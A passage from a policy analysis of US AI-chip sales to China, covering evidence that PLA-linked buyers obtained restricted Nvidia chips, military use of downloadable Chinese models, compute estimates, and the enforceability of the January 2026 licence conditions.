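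Baptista also found that Beihang University, which works on military aviation and space programmes, bought four A800s in April, and that Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, had earlier counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of those institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. In November, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that a blacklisted supercomputing centre was also getting Nvidia AI products.

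A university can have military ties without being part of the PLA. Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that feed China's arms industry. But The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that 26 percent of Northwestern Polytechnical's employed graduates and 24 percent of Beihang's went to defence contractors in 2019, so most went elsewhere. A Beihang graduate compared the university to American ones that do classified work for the Pentagon. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the United States would not expect China to sell its best chips to a laboratory that designs American missiles.

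The Chinese government has offered little rebuttal. One embassy spokesperson told The New York Times that China favoured cooperation and opposed turning technological issues into weapons. Another, Liu Chang, told The Wire China that Washington used national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies. Neither said whether the PLA had bought the chips. In 2025, China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI, according to Taipei Times (2025), and Northwestern Polytechnical did not answer Baptista's.

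Military-linked Chinese organizations very likely obtain restricted Nvidia chips, judging by the university records, the PLA's own orders and the American sanctions. None of this evidence suggests that Nvidia knowingly supplied the chips. WireScreen does not claim it did, and Bresnick thinks they likely came from third-party distributors.

### From possession to military work

The management school with two H200s probably wants them for business research or teaching rather than weapons work. The cybersecurity school's contracts covered the fine-tuning of AI models (extra training that adapts an existing model to a task) and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Both techniques could be used for defence, attack or ordinary doctoral research. The institute that ordered 24 A100s wanted them for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers run such simulations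 for both missiles and bridges, but missiles are a reasonable guess at this university.

The PLA's own requests are harder to read as innocent. McFaul and Bresnick found that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory sought 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which can help predict how an aircraft or ship will look to radar and heat sensors. Another notice, in July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia's H20s for a simulation system that could be useful in modelling weapons. WireScreen found that in January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit sought servers with A100-class chips and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The New York Times reported that the order was for four servers and that units working on simulations of nuclear explosions had also sought American chips.

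An earlier investigation, by The New York Times in 2024, came closer to showing actual use. It found that more than a dozen Chinese state organisations had bought banned chips and, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, that the chips went into research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. C4ADS (2024), which supported the investigation, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers, several of them on the Entity List for supporting China's military.

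This evidence makes military use likely, though less firmly established than possession. The PLA's stated purposes are military, and a unit that requests chips for password cracking presumably intends to use them for that. But the requests only describe plans, and Probasco and colleagues say that their documents do not show whether any of the projects produced a working system. The New York Times also raises the possibility that some units wanted the chips to take them apart and look for weaknesses. American rules forbid the sale in either case, but how much harm it does depends partly on what the units do with the chips.

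### Models trained on American chips

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without obtaining them. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia hardware and released them for anyone to download. A military unit can run a copy on its own computers, including ones with Huawei chips.

China's military, the PLA, plainly uses DeepSeek's models, or is trying to. In 2025 Reuters reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned them and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of military procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. McFaul and Bresnick describe some of these documents. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted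 it for propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration".

By late 2026 the PLA was looking at more models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI in November. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarizes its main military findings. The PLA had sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and had explored using DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to write software on isolated networks. It also wanted AI to draft medical records, so not all of this is about combat. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI company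 Zhipu several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered Reuters' questions about military use. A developer that publishes its model cannot easily control who runs it, so a PLA tender that names DeepSeek does not show that the company cooperated. The same applies to American developers. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA had very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as Chinese ones, in its intelligence work.

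The PLA would therefore have had usable language models even if DeepSeek had never bought an Nvidia chip. Chinese developers give it newer models that work well in Chinese and come from engineers it can hire. American chips have contributed a great deal to those models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of them, as The Wire China reports. That share may fall as companies such as Zhipu move to domestic chips.

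This route poses a problem for a conditional sale. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model on licensed H200s and then released it, the PLA would have the model even if an inspector found every chip where it was supposed to be.

### Whether the quantities matter

Nvidia now defends itself mostly by citing the quantities of chips involved. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the military's requests fell far short of this. He also said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". Nvidia also told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

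An estimate of "a few dozen" chips is too low, since Northwestern Polytechnical alone sought nearly 60 restricted chips in 2026. The 24 contracts from 2020 averaged about four chips each, and at that rate WireScreen's 540 records would total roughly 2,200 chips. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers. If every node had eight AI chips, that cluster alone would have about 3,800, more than the 2,200 estimated above. The number may be much smaller, since some nodes in a cluster often have no AI chips.

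The visible orders therefore probably total a few thousand chips, spread over several years and many units. That is well under 1 percent of the middle estimate of how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Secret purchases could raise the total a great deal, so any confident figure for the PLA's use is a guess. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess its scale.

However, most of the work in the PLA's requests needs far fewer than Rizzo's 100,000 chips. An army needs that many to train or serve a leading model, and commercial laboratories already do the training. Sixteen H100s were enough for the laboratory that wanted to model radar and infrared characteristics, and four servers were enough for the unit with the password cracker. For jobs of this size, a small diversion of chips gives a military team most of what it asked for.

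For small jobs, the PLA would probably not be much worse off without American chips. A few thousand of Huawei's chips, a tiny share of its yearly output, could replace every American chip in the visible orders, though they would be slower and some software would have to be rewritten. To that extent Huang's second prediction holds up. Whether civilian users could spare the Huawei chips depends on what they could use instead. The US commission reported that export controls are keeping the PLA behind, according to Stan (2026) in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*. Both views can be right, because the PLA could have enough chips for today's experiments but too few for the systems it hopes to deploy across its forces.

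The small number of chips involved also makes a ban on military use harder to enforce. If China imported 200,000 H200s a year under licence, inspectors could account for 99 percent of them and still leave 2,000 unaccounted for, about as many as PLA units appear to have openly sought over several years.

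## Can a ban on military use work if other chips can be moved to the military?

Imported chips could strengthen a country's military even if the military never uses them. When a Chinese company runs its models on American chips, it needs fewer Chinese chips, and Beijing can direct the spare ones to the PLA. This substitution does not break any licence condition, because the ban on military use covers only the American chips.

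### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a country makes 60 units of compute and gives 10 to its military and 50 to civilians. It then imports 40 units, promising that only civilians will use them, and moves 10 of its own units from civilians to the military.

| | Before the import | After the import |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 10 domestic | 20 domestic |
| Civilians | 50 domestic | 40 domestic, 40 imported |
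| Total | 60 | 100 |

The military's compute has doubled, and civilians still have 30 units more than before. An inspector who traced all 40 imported units would find them all doing civilian work in civilian data centres.

The government could have moved those 10 units without importing anything, but that would have left its civilians with 40 units instead of 50. The import lets it make the transfer without reducing civilian compute. That matters a lot if the government was reluctant to take compute from its companies, and very little if it would have done so anyway.

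Now suppose the military already had all the compute it wanted. The government would have no reason to move any chips to it, so the military would stay at 10 units and civilians would rise to 90. The dispute over substitution therefore depends mostly on whether China's military already has as much compute as it wants.

### Is the PLA short of compute?

Nvidia says China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare", and the "millions" are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, whereas the American chips in the PLA's visible orders probably total a few thousand over several years. China could equip even a much more ambitious army without importing chips or using a large share of Huawei's output. If 5,000 headquarters each ran a language model on six Ascends, the number that the military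 model Tianji appears to need, they would use 30,000 chips, or 2 percent of Huawei's estimated output in 2026.

It is harder to believe that China has chips to spare. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between Chinese demand for compute and its supply is still widening. When Beijing prepared to let in some H200s in July, analysts said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

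ITIF's claim that some Chinese capacity is idle has some support from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies would need at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents to train and serve their models (an H100-equivalent is the arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100). It then raised the figure to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 percent of the country's total capacity is in use at any time. If that assumption is right, the PLA could take thousands of idle chips without disrupting other work. But the 20 percent figure is based on conversations and other people's estimates, not measurements, and idle chips may be too old or too scattered to be much use.

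None of this shows how short of chips the PLA itself is. Civilian users could be short while the PLA is well supplied, and could even be short because the PLA is served first. The PLA's requests for Nvidia chips by name don't prove a shortage either, because a unit may want a better chip, or one that runs its existing software, without lacking compute in general. The PLA probably has enough compute for its present experiments but would run short if it put AI into service across its forces. If so, substitution is mainly a worry for the next few years, when the chips now on sale will still be running.

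### What limits the swap

Beijing cannot swap chips between civilians and soldiers as freely as the example implies, because price, secrecy and software all make this harder.

The military would still have to pay for any chips that imports free up. Epoch AI estimates that a reasonable price for Huawei's best 2026 chip is around $20,000, and most of the PLA's known AI projects have small budgets. However, imports can make Chinese chips cheaper or easier to get by reducing competition for them. Even if the PLA has all the compute it wants at current prices, it might want more if prices fell. Scarcity seems to raise prices sharply for small buyers in China. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,000 each for two H200s in October, while large Chinese customers reportedly faced prices of about $27,000 each earlier in the year, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean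 Fewer* (2026).

Secrecy can hinder or help substitution. Classified work needs computers that the military controls, so a unit may be unable to use spare capacity in a commercial cloud. Moving installed servers would be slow, and somebody might notice. It would be easier to send the PLA new Huawei chips that would otherwise have gone to a company that has just bought H200s. An outsider could detect this only by knowing who was originally due to receive the chips. Many PLA requests also now require domestic technology, so Huawei chips would suit those units better than diverted H200s.

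Software is probably the tightest limit. A program written for Nvidia's CUDA platform will not run on an Ascend without changes, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A military laboratory with years of simulation code written for Nvidia chips would face a smaller version of the same problem.

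Running a finished language model is much easier than training one. Cunningham reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 Preview, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend platform. So an Ascend chip freed for military use could summarise documents for a staff officer, but it might be a poor replacement for the A100s that an engineer uses to simulate airflow. The ban on military use still has some value for simulation, because it denies the engineer the more suitable chip.

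### The military gain as a sum

The effect of a sale on the military's compute is:

**Military gain = chips diverted + domestic chips freed and reassigned − domestic production displaced**

Each term has to measure compute because the chips differ so much in speed. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, since the two have the same arithmetic speed. The average Huawei Ascend made in 2026 counts as roughly 0.6, based on Epoch AI's figures.

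**Chips diverted** are licensed American chips that the military ends up using, whether it holds them or rents time on them. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened to an H200 sold under the new licences. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), so at most about 20,000 chips could have been diverted from those shipments. Large-scale diversion is still possible. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) reports that Huawei, which is on the US blacklist, likely used a front company to get nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

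**Domestic chips freed and reassigned** are Chinese chips that the military gets only because civilians have imports. There is no public evidence of this either, and it would be hard to find, because an investigator would need to know how many chips the PLA would have received without the sale. At most, ByteDance and Tencent could have freed about 34,000 average Ascends by using their 20,000 H200s only as replacements. That is many times the number of American chips in the PLA's visible orders, and slightly more than the 5,000 imaginary headquarters would need. But a company short of compute will usually keep its Ascends and add the H200s to them. Any Ascends it does give up will probably go to another company waiting for them, unless Beijing intervenes. The true figure so far is likely to be a small fraction of 34,000.

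**Domestic production displaced** is the output that Chinese chipmakers lose because customers buy American chips. The sum includes only the part that would have gone to the military, because losing a Huawei sale to a video-streaming company does not leave the PLA with fewer chips, at least not immediately.

This last term is close to zero at present. Huawei's output depends on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI calls this memory the key bottleneck, and an H200 sale does not reduce its supply. Beijing also protects demand for Huawei's chips. Phillips-Robins noted that, soon after Trump's announcement, China's Ministry of State Security was considering making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast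 that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market this year.

The effect of H200 sales on Huawei could grow. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, will have more than three times as much capacity to make the memory used in AI chips at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, each H200 sold might take a customer from it, and the lost income could mean fewer factories later, as supporters of the sales hope.

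Critics argue that when a civilian data centre uses an H200 instead of a Huawei Ascend, the Ascend becomes available to the army. Supporters argue that Huawei makes fewer Ascends as a result. Both cannot be true of the same chip, because an Ascend that is never made cannot go to the army. The critics have the stronger argument as long as Huawei sells all the chips it can produce, since it would still make the Ascend and someone else could use it.

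A ban on military use can only keep the sold chips themselves from the military. Even with perfect enforcement, the rival could use those chips for civilian work and move the other chips this frees up to its military. The most direct way to limit this is to sell fewer chips.

### How much compute the sales could add

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most detailed forecast just before Trump's announcement. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compared the compute that the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026, in nine scenarios. It relied on several assumptions:

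- Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. For training models, that money would buy about 70 percent as much compute.
- China's government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- Smugglers would continue to bring in some Blackwells.
- Chinese factories would make as many chips as before, so the American chips would add to China's supply without replacing any of it.
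- If chip factories had no spare capacity, production for China would reduce production for American customers.

With no exports and no smuggling, IFP expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it expected the United States to get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much, depending on how much China bought and how well American companies could use Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 lacks.

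The two ranges are not quite comparable because the sale scenarios include smuggling and the no-sale figures don't, so some of the drop comes from chips that Washington never licensed. IFP also assumed that Huawei's chips could not calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the Ascend 950, which Huawei was mass-producing by early 2026, can. The assumption that imports would not displace Chinese production has held up well.

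The January 2026 rule then limited sales of each chip to half the number that American customers had bought. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that this would allow about one million H200s. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he calculated that a million would raise the AI compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent over what Chinese chips alone would provide. That implies Chinese production equivalent to about 400,000 H200s.

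CNAS reached almost the same production figure, 390,000, by averaging two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 of them plus 100,000 of a stronger model. CNAS warned that production could be significantly higher if China got past its memory shortage. In March, IFP was more pessimistic about China's factories and estimated that a million American chips would be about four times what those factories could make in the year.

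China has made more than any of these forecasts allowed for. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production alone at 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, other Chinese companies made a little over a fifth of the domestic compute that China has acquired. If that share holds for 2026, total Chinese production will be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

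The US government had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The table compares the estimates, counting each approved chip as one H200. This slightly understates the AMD chips' computing power, since they are faster.

| Basis for Chinese production in 2026 | Production, in H200-equivalents | American chips added | Increase in new compute |
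|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, March | about 250,000 (implied) | 1 million | about 400% |
| CNAS, January | 390,000 | 890,000 | about 230% |
| McGuire, January | about 400,000 (implied) | 1 million | 250% |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 880,000 | 879,000 | about 100% |
| All Chinese makers, estimated from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk | about 1.1 million | 879,000 | about 80% |

So the approved chips would almost double the compute that China adds this year. This is far less than the early estimates suggested, but still a very large increase from one set of licences. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at about 23 million H100-equivalents, which is about 20 times China's. If every approved chip were delivered, that ratio would fall to about 11.

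The higher Chinese output may also be hard to repeat. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of this year's Ascends depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out in 2026. Half of the year's Ascends use slower memory and are best suited to processing the user's prompt, which is one stage of running a model. An H200 is more versatile, so comparing the chips by arithmetic speed probably undervalues it.

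These percentages refer to one year's additions. ChinaTalk estimates that China already had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The approved chips would add about 31 percent to the 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's estimate includes about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips, 460,000 of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and just over a million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

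Roughly two-thirds of China's compute was therefore foreign before the H200s arrived, and all of that foreign compute could already free domestic chips for the military. A company that trains its models in a Malaysian data centre needs fewer Ascends at home, just as if it had imported the chips. Refusing to sell H200s would not change that. Beijing wants to keep most of the H200s outside the mainland, but an H200 in Hong Kong can still free a Huawei chip in Shenzhen.

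The sales have changed very little so far. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August come to less than 2 percent of a year's Chinese production. The licence records list the approved chips as not yet shipped, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to a report that EconoTimes cites.

If all the approved chips did arrive, they would affect the American lead and the PLA quite differently. The lead depends on total compute, so every chip sold to China would narrow it, though CNAS points out that it would still widen again if American compute kept tripling each year while sales to China stayed fixed. The PLA's gain depends on how much compute it wants. If it wants another 30,000 Ascends, a sale of 879,000 H200s would help it no more by freeing Ascends from other uses than a sale of 20,000 would. The larger sale would help the PLA more only if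 it wants more compute than that, and outsiders can't be sure that it doesn't.

### Models trained on civilian chips

The military can also benefit without receiving any chips, as its use of DeepSeek's models shows. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips and several months, but copying it takes almost no resources, so a PLA unit that runs a copy on its own Ascend chips gets the result of the whole training run. The sum above leaves this out because it counts only the compute the military has.

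H200s are well suited to this kind of work. IFP estimated that Chinese laboratories could use them to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost, and expected Beijing to cover some of the difference. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the AI-policy think tank IAPS, calculates that 280,000 H200s would have brought DeepSeek's computing power level with that of Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as of March. Washington has approved about three times that many chips, divided among several companies.

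The PLA also has established AI suppliers. CNAS cites CSET research finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. CNAS sees the same pattern in the US, where the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Any country whose best AI comes from private companies will tend to buy its military AI from them.

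However, the PLA gains less than the full value of the model. Chinese companies would still train models without H200s, using Ascends, smuggled chips and rented ones, and the PLA could use those models, so licensed sales add only the improvement that H200s make possible. If the company publishes the model, every other army, including the American one, can download it too. The PLA also needs its own chips to run the model, so a better model and freed Ascends are worth more together than separately.

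A ban on military use could in principle cover models as well as chips, and the January rule has a clause on the transfer of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But such a clause probably could not stop the PLA from using a model that anyone can download. A seller who wants to limit this benefit has to limit how many chips go into training, and do so before the model exists, because withdrawing a licence later would not take back the PLA's copy.

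## What conditions does the United States attach, and have they held?

The January 2026 rule limits how many chips an American company may sell to China and who may use them. Even if an exporter meets every condition, officials may refuse the licence or attach further terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally keeps those terms confidential, so the rule is the best public guide to what the United States requires.

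### What the exporter certifies

The exporter, usually Nvidia or AMD, submits a nine-part certification. It can complete some parts from its own records but has to rely on the Chinese buyer for others.

| Condition | Who vouches | What BIS receives | Does it bear on military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip is below the performance limits | Exporter | Specifications | Barely |
| No harm to American supply | Exporter | Supporting data | No |
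| Sales to China at most half of US shipments | Exporter | Shipment totals | Indirectly, by limiting quantity |
| No military end use or end user | Exporter | A confirmation | Yes |
| Know-your-customer checks | Buyer, through the exporter | A description of the procedures | Yes |
| Remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | A list of names | Yes |
| Limits on passing on trained models | Cloud provider, through the exporter | The exporter's word that it has verified this | Yes |
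| Physical security | Exporter | A description | Slightly |
| Test of each shipment | Independent US laboratory | A certificate | No |

All of this happens before the chips leave the United States. The rule does not require buyers to report back afterwards or admit inspectors. Kessler told Congress in July that buyers had accepted inspections, presumably under the terms of individual licences.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, but it doesn't specify which elements it will check or how. The rule also appears to let an exporter apply with only a promise to certify later, as long as the certification arrives before the chips ship. If so, BIS could approve a sale before seeing how the buyer screens its customers.

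### Limits on the chip and the quantity

A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is just below them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so officials probably set the limits to fit products they had already decided to allow. McGuire says the new ceiling is 13 times the power that Washington previously permitted. The ceiling does little to restrict military use, because a chip below it can still simulate a missile.

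For each chip model, exports to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that the count starts at the model's launch, so several years of American purchases add to the allowance. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, could not qualify this way because it would have no American sales to count.

The cap on shipments is one of the easier conditions to enforce, because BIS could audit the shipment figures in Nvidia's sales records without going to China. It is also the only condition that limits substitution, in which Nvidia's chips free Chinese chips for the military.

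The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. McGuire doubts that anyone could credibly promise this while high-bandwidth memory is scarce worldwide. The condition protects American buyers and does not address the PLA's use of the chips.

The laboratory test is the strictest and most independent check in the rule. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved. It picks a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. That is the fact least in doubt, since nobody seriously suspects Nvidia of shipping stronger chips labeled as H200s, and the test does not check how the chips are used. The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to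 ByteDance hinges on conditions*, which carries a Reuters report, reports that many see the test as a way to collect the government's 25 percent.

### Keeping out military users

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence end uses or end users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No organisation on the Entity List may take part in the sale, and neither those organisations nor military users may have remote access to the chips, which rules out renting them as well as owning them. This clause does not mention the Pentagon's Chinese Military Companies list.

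Nvidia gives this confirmation but does not run the data centre, so it depends on the buyer's know-your-customer procedures to cover what happens inside. BIS said in a press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), that applicants must "demonstrate" that the buyer has adopted such procedures. The clause itself requires only that the exporter obtain a description of the procedures and pass it to BIS.

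Even a good description of what a cloud company does when a new customer opens an account would not show whether employees follow the procedure, or whether they would recognise a PLA unit that signed up through a research institute or a small contractor. Recognising one is difficult because many of the PLA's known orders were small enough to look like ordinary business.

The list of remote users is more useful than a description of procedures because BIS can compare the names with its own intelligence. The exporter must name any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A Chinese cloud provider would therefore have to name practically all the customers it plans to give access to its H200s. But the clause covers only intended users at the time of the application and sets no schedule for updating the list. A company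 that says it will use all its H200s itself has nobody to name, and BIS would need some other way to learn that it had started renting them out.

The physical security clause requires a description too. Locks and guards help prevent theft, but they don't stop a buyer who wants to share the chips, because the buyer controls access to them.

None of the nine parts requires anything from the Chinese government, which commands the PLA. All the assurances come from the exporter and the buyer, although older American rules can require an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry.

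The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports to China and Macau. Exports to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still face a presumption of denial. McGuire says this stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but also guarantees that the chips end up in China, where they are available for sensitive work. American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a data centre in Malaysia than one in China.

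### Trained models and open releases

One clause covers what users create with the chips. It applies when the buyer or an end user sells computing as a service, which under BIS's notes includes training and running models for customers. Such a company needs BIS's authorisation to transfer the weights of a model trained on the licensed chips to an end user the licence does not name. It also may not "directly or indirectly" give a military user remote access to anything trained on the chips.

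It is unclear how this clause applies to the Chinese practice of publishing model weights for anyone to download. Alibaba rents out computing and publishes its Qwen models. If it trained the next Qwen on licensed H200s and released the weights, it would be transferring them to anyone who downloaded them, including PLA units and others not named in any licence. Read literally, the clause forbids that without permission from BIS.

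BIS's explanatory notes to the rule do not mention weights, so other readings are possible. BIS could authorise publication in the licence. Or it could treat the clause as covering only private transfers to particular customers, because American export rules generally do not restrict published material. There is no public record of BIS using the clause to stop an open release.

The literal reading would make this the most demanding condition in the rule. It would restrict the PLA's easiest way to benefit from American chips, which is to download published models. The looser readings would not. The literal reading would also hurt Chinese developers a lot, since many of them win users through open releases, and some would probably prefer to train on other chips.

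Even under a strict reading, a laboratory that trains models for itself, publishes them and sells no computing service may fall outside the clause. DeepSeek sells access to its models, so it is probably covered. Chinese developers mix American and Chinese chips, and an outsider cannot tell from a finished model which chips produced it. The training logs might show this, but the developer keeps them.

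The ban on remote access by military users has a similar weakness. A company can fairly easily refuse a contract with a PLA unit, but it can hardly identify one officer among the millions of people who use a public chatbot.

### Who can prove a false promise?

McGuire's main objection is that the Commerce Department has few means of proving that a certification is knowingly false or that a buyer is violating it. The most likely buyers are cloud providers and AI developers such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which McGuire says have documented relationships with China's military and security services. McGuire therefore argues that an exporter who certifies that these companies will reliably deny the PLA access is contradicting public information. McGuire concludes that the rule would block most or all sales if officials applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original security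 concerns if they applied it loosely.

Others reached much the same judgement in early 2026. CNAS (2026) called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable" and said the administration could change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found the conditions hard to audit and enforce after delivery.

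Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on February 10 that the licence terms were "very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). He said the Commerce Department had worked out the terms with the State Department. When asked whether the Chinese could be trusted to respect the restrictions, Lutnick deferred to President Trump.

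This does not address the critics' doubt that Washington could find out what Nvidia's customers did. They accepted that the terms would bind Nvidia. Kessler's later statement about inspections was more relevant, and it would be more convincing with figures for how many inspections took place and what inspectors found.

The critics overlook that BIS can refuse the next licence on suspicion alone, even though it needs proof to punish an exporter for a false certification. Chinese companies have asked for far more chips than they have received, so a buyer who expects further deliveries has a reason to follow the conditions. This leverage works only if BIS hears of something suspicious and is willing to act on it, and it disappears once the buyer has all the chips it wants or Washington stops approving sales.

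### The ByteDance dispute

Nvidia initially resisted the terms. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), summarising a Reuters report of February 4, said that the administration was willing to let ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, buy H200s and had told Nvidia so about two weeks earlier. But Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including the know-your-customer requirement as drafted.

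Nvidia disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that "KYC is not the issue" and that, as an intermediary, it could not accept or reject conditions on its customers' behalf. It wanted "commercially practical" terms and warned that Chinese buyers would otherwise move to foreign alternatives.

Washington's process for setting licence terms helps explain the delay. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the department usually circulates a licence with proposed conditions to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Once they agree, the applicant sees the conditions and may suggest changes, which go back to all four departments. Nvidia also had to ask its customers what they would accept, and Beijing was still settling its own conditions for imports.

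The parties eventually reached an agreement. By May, ByteDance was among about 10 companies cleared to buy the H200, along with Alibaba, Tencent, the retailer JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The final wording is not public, so it is unclear whether Nvidia gave way or the government softened the requirement.

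The dispute is some evidence that the conditions were a real burden, since companies don't usually delay a valuable sale over terms that are easy to meet. But burdensome conditions can still fail to stop the PLA from using the chips.

### What Washington approved

On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published export licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law.

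Records released by a House committee include a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. By then, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 H200 and MI325X chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee named four of the buyers.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
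| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69% |

BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked for. In one application, dated December 19, 2025, Nvidia sought to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about three times what Tencent was later allowed. Strict screening of buyers could explain the gap, but the cap may account for much of it. CNAS had estimated that the cap would allow almost 900,000 chips, and BIS approved slightly fewer. Some applications may also have been pending in May, so BIS had not necessarily refused the other 2.6 million chips.

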